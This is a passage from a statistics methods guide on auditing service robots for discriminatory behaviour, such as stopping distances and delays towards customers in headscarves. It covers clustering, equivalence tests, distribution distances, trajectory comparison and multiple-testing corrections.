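The standard deviation of 25 cm is an assumption, and the number of encounters needed depends heavily on it. In *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (2020), the distances people kept from a small robot had a standard deviation of 11.3 cm. In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026), 41 people clicked a mouse to stop an approaching humanoid robot, and the reported standard errors of about 7.5 cm imply a standard deviation of nearly 50 cm. People chose the distances in both studies, and a robot's own stopping distances could vary more or less. Investigators should measure the spread in a pilot. If they can halve it from the assumed 25 cm, for example by visiting only in quiet periods, they need 39 encounters per group instead of 154.

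The formula also assumes that every encounter is independent, as if 154 different people in each group each came once. Twenty passes by the same tester are alike because she has the same face, height and gait every time. This is clustering: observations that share a tester, a place or a session resemble one another, which reduces the information they carry. The intraclass correlation ρ measures it. For testers, it is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between them:

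ρ = variance between testers / (variance between testers + remaining variance)

With m passes per tester, the design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the required number of passes. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, give it as:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 passes per tester and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each group therefore needs 154 × 2.9, or about 447, passes, which requires 23 testers.

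An intraclass correlation of 0.1 may be too low. In *Should a small robot have a small personal space?*, the standard deviation of distance was 4.9 cm for one person over three sessions and 11.3 cm across participants, which suggests a correlation of about 0.8. Those participants chose where to stand, so scripted testers who stand on a mark should differ less. But if a robot's detector reacts strongly to individual faces or clothes, the correlation could be high for testers too. A correlation of 0.8 would give a design effect of 16.2.

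### Why more passes cannot replace more testers

Suppose investigators have only three testers per group but as much time as they like. With a total standard deviation of 25 cm and ρ = 0.1, the variance between testers is 62.5 cm². The standard error of the gap is:

√[2 × 25² × (1 + (m − 1) × 0.1) / (3 × m)]

| Passes per tester | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 cm |
| 20 | 7.8 cm |
| 100 | 6.7 cm |
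| 1,000 | 6.5 cm |
| Unlimited | 6.5 cm |

As m grows, the standard error falls towards √(2 × 62.5 / 3), or 6.5 cm, which comes entirely from differences between the six women. Even if the investigators knew how much testers vary, the 95% interval would extend almost 13 cm either side of the estimate. A true gap of 8 cm would give a significant result in at most about a quarter of such audits. With three testers per group, an audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 cm or more.

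Hemming and colleagues, who were designing medical trials with a fixed number of midwifery teams, derive a quick check. The number of clusters per group must exceed n × ρ, where n is the number of independent encounters the study would otherwise need. For the pharmacy, 154 × 0.1 is 15.4, so no amount of patience will make 15 testers per group enough. Sixteen can do it only at great expense:

| Testers per group | Passes per tester | Passes per group |
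|---|---|---|
| 16 | 231 | 3,696 |
| 20 | 31 | 620 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 |
| 40 | 6 | 240 |

Each tester can be compared with herself, with and without a headscarf, so what matters is how much the difference between the two conditions varies from one woman to the next. If that difference has a standard deviation of 5 cm and everything else stays the same, 12 testers who each make 20 visits in each condition give about 80% power. That is 480 visits, compared with 920 visits by 46 women if each woman appeared in only one condition. The 144-visit protocol for the pharmacy, with only four visits per tester in each condition, would be much too small if stopping distances varied by 25 cm. For a wheelchair, an accent or skin colour, investigators often cannot use the same person in both conditions, so they have to recruit more people.

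### Mixed models, clustered standard errors and the wild bootstrap

Real audits are untidier than the table of six testers. Some visits fail, and branches differ in layout. Analysts therefore often use a model that handles all the visits together. A mixed model describes the distance on each visit as a sum:

Y = μ + (β + bᵢ) × G + aᵢ + cⱼ + e

Here μ is the average distance for bare-headed testers, G is 1 for a headscarf and 0 otherwise, and β is the average gap. aᵢ is the extra room that tester i gets whatever she wears, bᵢ is how much her gap differs from the average, cⱼ is the effect of branch j, and e is the remainder. Fitting the model gives estimates of how much these last four terms vary, which are used to calculate the standard error of β.

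*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* gives an example of such a split: differences between participants made up 29% of the variance, differences between test items made up 6%, and the remaining 65% was residual. In a robot test, the testers correspond to the test items. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* argues that few brain-imaging researchers would compare five highly variable people with five others, yet many make the same mistake with the pictures or sounds they present. The remedy is to treat the items as a random sample too, as aᵢ and bᵢ do for testers.

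Leaving out bᵢ is a common shortcut. Gao and colleagues' model has a term for each participant's general preference but none for how much the robot's arm posture affected that participant, so it assumes that posture shifts everyone's distance equally. This matters little for an effect of more than 30 cm, which they found when the robot held its arms straight out instead of down. For a gap of 8 cm, leaving out bᵢ could make the standard error much too small.

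Clustered standard errors make fewer assumptions. The analyst estimates the gap as if all visits were independent, then calculates its uncertainty from how far each tester's visits, taken together, depart from the model. One version drops each tester in turn and recalculates the gap. In the table of six testers, the gap ranges from 6.8 cm without tester C to 10 cm without tester D. With G clusters, the squared standard error is:

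(G − 1) / G × the sum of (gap without cluster g − gap with all clusters)²

For the six testers, this gives 5/6 × 7.2 = 6, and the square root is 2.4 cm, the same as before. The calculation becomes complicated only when testers make unequal numbers of visits or appear in just one condition.

The wild cluster bootstrap creates artificial data in which the headscarf has no effect. In its usual form, the analyst fits a model without a group difference and records how far each visit's result departs from the model's prediction. The analyst then tosses a coin for each tester to decide whether to keep all her departures as they are or reverse all their signs. The analyst adds the departures back to the predictions, estimates the gap again, and divides it by its standard error. After several thousand rounds, the p value is the share of rounds in which this ratio was farther from zero than in the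 real data. Tossing one coin per tester, instead of one per visit, preserves the correlation between visits by the same woman.

These methods usually agree when there are dozens of similar clusters, but they may disagree when there are few. *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2026) shows this using data from an experiment on 627 female students in 12 university classes. Some students in four of the classes met successful women who had studied economics, and the experiment tested whether this led them to take another economics course. MacKinnon analysed the data in many ways, then checked the methods by applying them to thousands of artificial data sets with no true effect. A sound method should give a false alarm in 5% of them.

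| Method | p value | False alarms with a made-up treatment | False alarms in simulations with ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring clusters | .040 | 5.3% | 10.1% |
| Usual clustered standard errors | .021 | 18.7% | 10.9% |
| Clustered, dropping one class at a time | .055 | 9.4% | 2.5% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | .040 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Redrawing whole classes at random | .102 | 2.4% | 1.5% |

The most common method gave the strongest apparent evidence and the most false alarms. Its standard error was even smaller than the standard error that ignored clusters, which is a warning sign. The wild bootstrap's false alarm rate was the closest to 5% across the two checks. MacKinnon concludes that the students' classes probably mattered little and that there is modest evidence of an effect.

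The methods disagree because each must estimate variation between clusters from only a few clusters, and each corrects for this differently. Unequal clusters make the problem worse. MacKinnon's 12 classes had between 12 and 104 students, and by one measure they were equivalent to only about 8.5 equal ones. The wild bootstrap can miss true effects when few clusters receive the treatment, and *Randomization Inference* (2024) notes that with few clusters it seems to be valid only if they are fairly similar. An audit in which every tester makes the same number of visits in each condition comes close to meeting this requirement. Investigators who have less control over their clusters can get contradictory results. For example, Legewie and colleagues found an overall gap in Berlin that was significant with a wild bootstrap but not with clustered standard errors.

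Analysts must also decide what counts as a cluster. *The Many Misspellings of Albuquerque*, a reanalysis of a housing audit, reports that many of the audit's results no longer held when the analysis clustered by city instead of by pair of testers. For robots, the right cluster may be a session. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, notes that each job in a run depends on the state left by earlier jobs, so an analysis that treats jobs as independent understates the uncertainty. The same problem arises with the pharmacy robot if nobody restarts it between visits.

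Visits can also share both a tester and a branch. For such cases, MacKinnon describes the cautious approach of calculating standard errors clustered by tester, by branch and by both, and using the largest. But four branches are too few to show how much a thousand branches differ, whatever formula is used, so the pharmacy audit's overall conclusion should cover only those four.

The simplest main analysis for the audit subtracts each tester's average distance without a headscarf from her average distance in one, then applies the permutation test that reverses the signs of these differences. The registered plan should name this as the main analysis. A mixed model can then serve as a check. If it gives a much smaller p value, auditors should question the model's assumptions before concluding that the robot discriminates.

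### Why finding no gap does not show equal treatment

Suppose the manufacturer repeats the audit with three testers per group, gets a p value of .40 and announces that its robot treats everyone alike. With so few testers, the audit would probably have given much the same result even if the robot had kept 8 cm farther from customers in headscarves. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls reading a non-significant p value as proof of no difference one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

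In a study by Gao and colleagues, 41 participants stopped an approaching robot in a narrow room and in a room twice as wide. The overall difference between rooms was not significant (p = .11). Gao and colleagues combined the rooms for a later calculation but warned readers not to take this as evidence that the rooms were equivalent. When the robot approached with bent arms, people stopped it on average at 68 cm in the narrow room and 76 cm in the wide one, the same 8 cm difference as in the pharmacy.

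An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It tests whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The analyst first assumes that the true gap is at least as large as the margin, in one direction or the other, and then tries to reject both possibilities. With a margin of 5 cm, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, would calculate two ratios:

t₁ = (gap + 5) / standard error

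t₂ = (gap − 5) / standard error

Suppose a new audit with 12 testers, each taking part in both conditions, finds a gap of 1.2 cm with a standard error of 1.7 cm. Then t₁ is 6.2 / 1.7 = 3.65 and t₂ is −3.8 / 1.7 = −2.24. With 12 testers, t₁ has to be above 1.80 and t₂ below −1.80. Both tests pass, with p values of .002 and .024, so the investigators can conclude that the gap is smaller than 5 cm in either direction. Equivalently, they can check whether the 90% confidence interval, here −1.9 to 4.3 cm, lies entirely between −5 and 5 cm. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests is one-sided at the 5% level.

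Running the ordinary test as well gives four possible verdicts. These examples all have 12 testers:

| Gap | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 cm | 1.7 cm | −2.5 to 4.9 cm | −1.9 to 4.3 cm | Equal within the margin |
| 1.2 cm | 4.0 cm | −7.6 to 10.0 cm | −6.0 to 8.4 cm | Unresolved |
| 2.5 cm | 0.8 cm | 0.7 to 4.3 cm | 1.1 to 3.9 cm | A real gap, but within the margin |
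| 8.0 cm | 1.2 cm | 5.4 to 10.6 cm | 5.8 to 10.2 cm | A real gap, larger than the margin |

The first two audits found the same gap, and it would not be significant in either audit under an ordinary test, but only the first audit supports a claim of equal treatment.

Proving such a claim takes many encounters. With separate groups and a standard deviation of 25 cm, a 5 cm margin is 0.2 standard deviations. According to Lakens's table, 80% power requires 429 independent encounters per group, even if the true gap is exactly zero. The design effect of 2.9 raises this to about 1,245 encounters per group, spread over 63 testers. Pairing reduces the number of testers needed here too. If each woman's own gap, averaged over her visits, has a standard deviation of 6 cm across women, about 15 testers are enough.

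### Where a margin can come from

The verdict depends on the margin, so investigators need a reason for their choice of margin that doesn't depend on the result. *Making 'null effects' informative* cites a medical example, a margin of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale of back pain, chosen because that is the change at which patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". Investigators could do the same for robots by having one stop at slightly different distances and asking people when it seemed more reserved. No such threshold seems to be available yet for a robot's stopping distance, so the 5 cm margin is provisional. The best support for it is indirect. In *Should a small robot have a small personal space?*, each person's distance from a robot varied by about 5 cm from one session to the next, which suggests that people don't care about its position to the nearest centimetre.

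But a margin based on what one person notices on one visit may be too generous. Customers can compare their experiences, and a gap too small to notice may come with others that they do notice, such as a slower approach. The margin also has to fit the number of encounters. If a delivery robot makes one group wait an extra half-second at every door, the delay may be too short for any customer to notice and still take up a good deal of the group's time over a year.

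Margins based on safety are firmer where a physical limit exists. If a wheelchair user needs 150 cm to turn and the robot normally leaves 152 cm, the margin on the near side is 2 cm. There is no comparable limit on the far side, and Lakens's test allows the two margins to differ. Existing safety standards are less helpful in the headscarf case. Gao and colleagues explain that the relevant ISO standards cover the physical hazards of driverless industrial trucks and industrial robots. The standards do not define the distance at which an approach becomes socially unacceptable.

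Where theory and practice give no margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers' sample can reliably detect. This suits psychology better than audits. With 100 people per group, the margin for an equivalence test would be 0.414 standard deviations, which for the pharmacy is more than 10 cm. A manufacturer could run a small audit to get a wide margin, and a robot with a true gap of 8 cm would then have a fair chance of showing a gap small enough to be declared equal within that margin. A regulator or the customers' representatives should set the margin, and the sample size should be based on it.

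### Long waits and lopsided data

Averages suit stopping distances reasonably well, but they suit delays less well because most delays are short and a few are very long. For example, the robot might answer 90% of each group's requests in 4 seconds, while the other 10% take 10 seconds for customers without a headscarf and 60 seconds for customers with one.

| | Headscarf | No headscarf | Difference |
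|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 s | 4 s | 0 s |
| Average | 9.6 s | 4.6 s | 5 s |
| 95th percentile | 60 s | 10 s | 50 s |

If one in ten people in headscarves waits 50 seconds longer and the rest wait no longer, the mean delay for the group is 5 seconds longer, even though nobody waits 5 seconds longer. Quantile differences show this uneven pattern. To calculate one, the analyst chooses a share of visits, such as 50% or 95%, finds the delay that this share of visits does not exceed in each group, and subtracts one delay from the other. If the robot ignores 3% of requests and the analyst counts these as the longest delays, the 95th percentile is still a number of seconds, but the 99th is not, because it falls among the ignored requests.

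*CALM* contains a real example, with arm postures in place of groups. On average, people stopped the robot farther away when its arms were held straight out than when they were lowered, by 36 cm in the narrow room and 31 cm in the wide one. But the distance that was enough for 80% of people rose by 59 cm, from 88 to 147 cm. People who wanted more room than average seem to have reacted more strongly to the outstretched arms, and a designer who looked only at averages would have underestimated how much space they needed. Part of the increase arose because the study measured distance from the robot's centre, and the robot's hands reached 45 cm forward.

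To estimate the uncertainty of these percentiles, Gao and colleagues drew 41 participants at random from their sample, allowing repeats, and kept all the observations of each person drawn. They recalculated the percentiles, repeated this 5,000 times, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same method works for testers, but estimating a high percentile takes many visits. With 48 visits per condition, only two or three lie beyond the 95th percentile, and one queue at the counter could produce all of them.

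A permutation test works as easily with medians and percentiles as with averages, since the analyst only has to calculate a different number after each reshuffle. If all the delays are above zero, the analyst can also take logarithms first and compare the groups by ratio. Tomek and colleagues mention a convention in drug testing, where two products count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their averages lies between 0.80 and 1.25. For a typical wait of 40 seconds, those limits would be 32 and 50 seconds. Because the limits come from pharmacology, they don't establish whether such a difference is fair to customers.

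Limits on the measure itself can squeeze a gap. If the aisle is so narrow that the robot has to stop between 90 and 100 cm from everyone, an 8 cm difference in its preferred distance may shrink to 2 cm. If the software never allows less than 90 cm, many visits will pile up at that value. Investigators should plot the distances before they average them and test in a place where the robot has room to behave differently. A share of time close to the customer can run only from 0% to 100%, and near either end an ordinary interval may include impossible values. Resampling whole testers avoids that. (Looking at several measures or percentiles also creates more chances of a false alarm, which needs its own correction.)

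### The robot's own variation from run to run

A robot may stop at different distances even when nothing around it has changed, because sensor readings vary, wheels slip, and some learned policies choose their actions partly at random. If a robot stops 100 cm from a simulated customer in one run and 108 cm away in the next, with only a headscarf added, the headscarf may not have caused the 8 cm difference.

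To measure this variation, investigators put a mannequin on a mark and have the robot approach it 20 times, restarting the robot before each run and changing nothing else. Suppose the stopping distances have a standard deviation of 10 cm. Two single runs will then typically differ by about 14 cm (10 × √2) by chance, so one pair of runs is useless as evidence. With ten runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference between the average distances is 4.5 cm, so a difference of 8 cm could still be due to chance. With 50 runs in each, the standard error is 2 cm, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation for a difference of 8 cm.

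One way to check the analysis is to split the runs with a bare-headed mannequin into two random halves and compare them as if they were different groups. A sound analysis should find a "significant" difference in about 5% of such splits. If it finds one much more often, the analysis is faulty.

Recent work on robot arms shows that results vary substantially between repeated runs. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports twelve comparisons in which trained policies were run twice on the same ten placements of an object. The result for a single placement was only weakly repeatable. *RoboDojo* (2026) repeated its real-world tests of three policies three times. Small differences in placement, contact and perception affected individual outcomes but largely averaged out over 18 tasks. An audit of stopping distance has only one task, so it has to average over repeated runs instead.

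Those runs need not be spread evenly. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, measured how much the score on each of 42 tasks varied over eight rounds. It then ran the 23 most variable tasks on four layouts each and the other 19 on one. These 111 runs gave a steadier overall score than the 126 needed to run every task three times. Pharmacy investigators could likewise schedule more visits to the branches where the robot's behaviour varies most, provided each branch keeps the same weight in the average.

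Run-to-run variation also indicates how much repeating identical runs can help. If the standard deviation is 10 cm across identical runs and 25 cm across all visits, the robot's own randomness accounts for 100 of the 625 cm² of variance, or 16%. Most of the rest comes from differences between testers, branches and temporary conditions, so fifty repeats with the same mannequin will average out only the robot's 16%.

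Results can also vary between policies trained in the same way. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* also compared policies trained on the same demonstrations with different random starting conditions. For one type of policy, results varied so much between runs and between training rounds that two policies per setting could not show whether a drop in performance was real. An audit of the robots now in the shops can ignore this variation, because they all use one finished policy. But a manufacturer that claims its training method produces fair robots has to train several policies and audit each one. The policies are then the clusters, so a thousand visits to one robot count as a single case.

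## Comparing whole trajectories, several behaviours and several groups

Suppose the pharmacy robot stops exactly 120 cm from every bare-headed customer. For customers in headscarves, it stops at 80 cm on half of visits and 160 cm on the rest, perhaps because its detector misses dark scarves and responds too strongly to bright ones. Both groups average 120 cm, so a test of averages would find no difference, even though the robot never stops at 120 cm for a customer in a headscarf. Investigators can catch such cases by comparing whole distributions, whole trajectories or several behaviours at once, but each added comparison raises the risk of a false alarm.

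### Three ways to compare distributions

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one group would have to move to match those in the other. Let X be the stopping distance for a bare-headed customer and Y the distance for a customer in a headscarf. Investigators pair the visits of one group with those of the other so that the gaps within pairs are as small as possible on average:

W = the smallest average of |X − Y| over all possible pairings

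In the example, every pairing matches 120 cm with either 80 or 160 cm, so W is 40 cm. With a single measure and groups of equal size, the best pairing matches the two groups' distances in order, from shortest to longest. W is then the average absolute difference between the groups' quantiles.

The energy distance compares gaps between the groups with gaps inside each group. If X′ and Y′ are second, independent visits from the same groups as X and Y, it is:

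2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Two visits from different groups always differ by 40 cm here. Two visits by bare-headed customers never differ, and two visits by customers in headscarves differ by 80 cm half the time, or 40 cm on average. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 40 − 0 − 40 = 40 cm. The name comes from physics. *Two-Sample Testing with Missing Data via Energy Distance* (2025) explains that a similar sum there gives the energy between two systems beyond what each contains by itself.

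Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces distance with similarity. A function called a kernel gives two identical visits a similarity of 1 and very different visits a similarity near 0. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/γ²), where γ sets how quickly similarity fades. The squared discrepancy is:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

The next table adds a case in which the robot stops, on average, 8 cm farther from one group than from the other. Stopping distances in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 cm.

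| Case | Wasserstein | Energy distance | MMD² (γ = 40 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 120 cm against 80 or 160 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm | 0.77 |
| Same spread, averages 8 cm apart | 8 cm | 1.4 cm | 0.02 |

All three measures are zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough visits each can detect a difference in average, in spread or in rare extremes. The Wasserstein distance is the easiest to interpret because it is in centimetres. The discrepancy depends heavily on γ. With γ at 400 cm, the kernel treats 80 and 160 cm as nearly the same, and MMD² in the first case drops from 0.77 to 0.0003. None of the three has a sign, so investigators also need averages or quantiles to tell which customers the robot stayed farther from.

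Chance alone makes these measures positive, even when a robot treats everyone alike. With 48 visits in each condition and a standard deviation of 25 cm, such a robot will typically produce a Wasserstein distance of 6 or 7 cm. Investigators should therefore compare the observed value with values computed after reshuffling the labels, as they would for an average.

Distribution distances are most useful for comparing several behaviours at once. Suppose a robot approaches quickly half the time and stops close half the time, whoever the customer is, but when the customer wears a headscarf, the fast approaches are the ones that end close. Speed and distance each have the same distribution in both groups, and only their combination differs. To compare combinations, investigators first divide each measure by its standard deviation, so that centimetres and seconds count equally.

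The Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate when there are many measures. With d measures, where d is at least three, its estimation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) as the number of visits n grows (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015, *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*). Halving the error takes 8 times as many visits with three measures and 1,024 times as many with ten. The estimation error of MMD does not depend on d in this way, although adding irrelevant measures may still reduce the chance of detecting a real difference. For more than two groups, *Comparing a Large Number of Multivariate Distributions* (2019) calculates MMD for every pair of groups and compares the largest value with its permutation distribution.

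### Comparing curves point by point

A trajectory also shows when or where a difference arises. The robot might approach every customer at the same speed until it is 2 m away, then slow down sooner for some than for others. To find such a difference, investigators align the trajectories by time since detection or by distance to the customer, and compare the groups at each of, say, 100 points.

Testing those 100 points separately is misleading. If the points were independent and the robot treated everyone alike, the chance of at least one p value below .05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Neighbouring points are similar, so the real chance is lower, but it is still 40% if the 100 points carry as much information as ten independent ones. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .0005 here. If the data are equivalent to only ten independent points, this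 correction cuts the false alarm rate to about 0.5%, far below the intended 5%, and the test misses real differences.

A permutation test on the largest difference takes account of the similarity between neighbouring points automatically. For the audit with 12 testers, it works like this:

1. Subtract each tester's average curve without a headscarf from her average curve in one.

2. At each of the 100 points, average the 12 differences and divide by the standard error. Keep the largest result, ignoring its sign.

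3. Reverse the sign of a tester's entire difference curve, or leave it alone, for all 4,096 combinations of testers. Keep the largest result each time.

4. The p value is the share of combinations whose largest result is at least as large as the real one.

Suppose the largest result exceeds 3.4 in only 5% of combinations. Investigators can then mark every point where the real curve exceeds 3.4. If the headscarf has no effect, the risk of marking any point is 5%. For a single point tested by itself, the threshold would be 2.2. *Investigation of FWER and Power for Methodological Changes* (2025) uses the same idea for curves that record where people look, keeping the maximum from each reshuffle. *Hypothesis Tests with Functional Data for Surface Quality Change Detection* (2022) keeps the smallest p value instead. It also uses the median p value to test for a difference over at least half of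 the curve, and the largest p value to test for a difference at every point.

The choice of correction for multiple tests can change whether an analysis finds an effect. Naouma and Pataky (2019), in *A comparison of random-field-theory and false-discovery-rate inference results*, reanalysed data on human movement with several methods. One data set contained measurements of the sideways force on the ground as seven people ran at four speeds. Uncorrected tests at 100 points found a link between speed and force, as did false-discovery-rate control, which limits the share of false positives among the points marked as significant. The Bonferroni correction found no link, nor did random field theory, which calculates a threshold from the smoothness of the curves. Naouma and Pataky also cite an estimate that 73% to 81% of original research reports in applied biomechanics use several uncorrected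 analyses.

Investigators who know where a difference would matter can test only that stretch, such as the last 2 m of the robot's approach. Pataky, Robinson and Vanrenterghem (2016), in *Region-of-interest analyses of one-dimensional biomechanical trajectories*, show that testing a single number and testing the whole curve are the two extremes of this method, and that a well-chosen region makes real differences easier to detect. Investigators have to choose the region before they see the curves, because choosing the stretch where the groups happen to lie farthest apart makes false alarms more likely again.

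### When alignment hides a delay

Suppose the robot always covers 3 m at 0.6 m/s, which takes five seconds, but it starts one second after it detects a bare-headed customer and three seconds after it detects a customer in a headscarf. The common scale determines what investigators see:

| Aligned by | Point | No headscarf | Headscarf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 s after detection | 0.6 m/s | 0 m/s |
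| Time | 4 s after detection | 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| Time | 7 s after detection | 0 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| Remaining distance | 2 m to go | 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| Remaining distance | 1 m to go | 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s |

The curves are identical when aligned by remaining distance, so they do not show the two-second delay. Aligning them by time shows the delay, but as a difference in speed, which could mislead a reader into thinking that the robot drives more slowly towards some customers than others.

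Curves can differ in height, which statisticians call amplitude variation, or in timing, which they call phase variation. Aligning the curves removes phase variation. This helps when the robot starts at a different moment on every visit, because the average speed curve would otherwise be lower and wider than any real one. In *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation*, Marron, Ramsay and colleagues (2015) warn that leaving phase variation in often inflates the variance and blurs the structure of the data. But *Combined Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variations in Functional Data* (2016) gives an example in which the main pattern that remained after alignment contained no trace of an obvious difference in timing. Stretching every encounter to run from 0% to 100%, as biomechanics researchers often do with steps, also removes differences in how long the encounters took.

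*Functional Data Analysis* (2023) recommends aligning the curves only if timing doesn't matter, and otherwise analysing both kinds of variation. Timing always matters in a discrimination audit, because waiting is one of the possible harms. One simple solution is to plot both the robot's speed and the time since it detected the customer against the remaining distance. With 2 m to go, the robot's speed is the same for both customers, but 2.7 seconds have passed for the bare-headed customer and 4.7 for the customer in a headscarf.

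### Guessing the group from the robot's movements

Investigators may not know which feature of a trajectory differs. A classifier test lets a model search for it. If the robot treats both groups alike, nobody should be able to tell from its movements alone who was standing in front of it. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the steps:

1. Label each recording of the robot's movements with the customer's group, using equal numbers from each.

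2. Divide the recordings at random into a training set and a test set.

3. Train a model on the training set to guess the group.

4. Count how often it guesses correctly on the test set, which it has not seen.

5. Compare that count with coin-tossing. With n independent test recordings and no real difference, the number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution with probability ½.

With 100 test recordings, the model needs at least 59 correct guesses for a p value below .05. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives about 150 test recordings for 80% power if the model's true accuracy is 60%, and about 620 if it is 55%. Using more of the recordings for training improves the model but leaves fewer for the test.

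Accuracy also depends on the type of model. In the example at the start of this section, a model limited to one cut-off might learn to predict a headscarf for any distance over 140 cm. It would be right about every bare-headed customer and half of those wearing headscarves, or 75% of customers overall. A more flexible model could learn to predict a headscarf for both very short and very long distances, and would always be right.

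A simple difference in averages is better tested directly than with a classifier. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, showed that in an idealised version of this problem the classifier's power improves with more data at the best possible rate, but it still needs more data than a direct test. If stopping distances have a standard deviation of 25 cm and the groups differ by 8 cm, the best guess of a person's group from distance alone is right only 56% of the time. Distinguishing that from chance takes about 380 test recordings plus those for training, while comparing the averages takes 308 visits in total.

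Investigators must put all of a tester's recordings in either the training set or the test set. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* illustrates why with two healthy people, who walk at 1.0 and 0.4 m/s, and two patients with Parkinson's disease, who walk at 0.6 and 0.2 m/s. A model tested on new people is right about half the time, but one trained on other recordings of the same four people is always right, because it can identify each person by speed and look up their diagnosis. A robot's movements may identify each tester just as easily. Guesses about 100 recordings of five testers are also not independent, so the binomial calculation is invalid. Investigators should instead reshuffle the labels in ways the lottery could have produced and retrain the model each time.

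High accuracy shows that the robot behaves differently towards the groups, but the difference may be harmless. If the robot stops 100 cm from one group and 101 cm from the other, and each distance varies with a standard deviation of only 2 mm, a model will identify the group correctly 99% of the time, even though no customer would notice the difference. The test also flags justified differences, such as extra turning room for wheelchair users. As Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest, investigators can find out what the model relies on by looking at the recordings it classifies most confidently and the features that influence it most. The investigators then need to measure those features in centimetres or seconds on new visits and judge whether the differences matter.

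### When the customer's own movement gives her away

The model may succeed without any unequal treatment if the recordings contain information about how the customer moved, because the way people walk can reveal their gender and age. In *From Face to Gait*, Catruna, Cosma and Radoi (2021) report a score of 91% for inferring gender from gait, on a measure that combines missed and false cases. But they trained the system on labels from face-analysis software, so it may also have learned that software's errors. In *You Are How You Walk* (2023), many models could infer age from step counts, mainly because older people walk more slowly.

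The distance between robot and customer changes whenever either of them moves, so a model that is given this distance can learn the customer's gait. It can also learn the tracking errors typical of her group. Investigators should therefore give the model only the robot's own position and speed. Even these can carry information about the customer, because a robot that matches its pace to hers will move more slowly beside older people. Having testers stand still on a mark removes most of this problem.

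For recordings of ordinary customers, investigators need a baseline, and *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) provides a model for one. The study examined software that lists the objects or activities in a photograph. One classifier guessed the gender of the person pictured from the correct list, and another guessed it from the software's output. In photographs balanced so that each object appeared about equally often with men and with women, guesses from the correct lists were right 53% of the time and guesses from the output 63%. For activities, the figures were 54% and 75%. The software's output therefore seemed to reveal gender through more than the objects and activities themselves. Some of the gap may instead arise because the correct lists contained only yes or no for each item, while the outputs were detailed scores with more room for clues.

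For the pharmacy robot, one model would predict the customer's group from the situation before the robot reacted, such as the hour, the queue and the customer's speed at the door. A second model would use the same information plus the robot's movements. If the second does clearly better on new customers, the robot's behaviour is related to the group in a way that the recorded situation does not explain. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) describes formal tests for this, which compare two groups after controlling for other variables. Like any statistical adjustment, they can account only for recorded circumstances.

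### Correcting for many measures

An audit that compares three groups with everyone else on six measures involves 18 tests. If each test used the usual 5% threshold, the tests were independent and the robot treated everyone alike, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 60%. Only the main comparison named in the registered plan keeps the 5% threshold, because it is a single test. The other results are secondary.

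Two corrections are common for secondary results. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. It orders the p values of m tests from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with .05 / m, the next with .05 / (m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the results that an analysis declares significant. To hold it at 5%, the Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest p value that is no greater than its rank × .05 / m, and accepts that result and every smaller one. With six invented p values, the two methods give quite different results:

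| Measure | p value | Holm's limit | Passes Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Passes Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | .004 | .0083 | Yes | .0083 | Yes |
| Delay | .012 | .0100 | No | .0167 | Yes |
| Smallest distance | .019 | .0125 | No | .0250 | Yes |
| Approach speed | .030 | .0167 | No | .0333 | Yes |
| Time within 1 m | .045 | .0250 | No | .0417 | No |
| Time to collision | .600 | .0500 | No | .0500 | No |

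Holm's method suits a public accusation, where one false claim could discredit the audit. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a first search for behaviours to examine in a second audit, where a false positive leads only to some extra visits. Neither method takes into account that stopping distance and smallest distance provide nearly the same information. The permutation test on the largest difference does, and investigators can apply it to six measures just as they would to 100 points on a curve.

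### Groups with few people

A robot might treat women in headscarves and wheelchair users normally, but not women who wear a headscarf and use a wheelchair. Checking for such intersections increases the number of groups to compare. Two genders, three age bands, and the presence or absence of a headscarf and of a mobility aid make 24 groups. With 480 recorded visits, the average would be only 20 per group, and the rarest groups would have far fewer.

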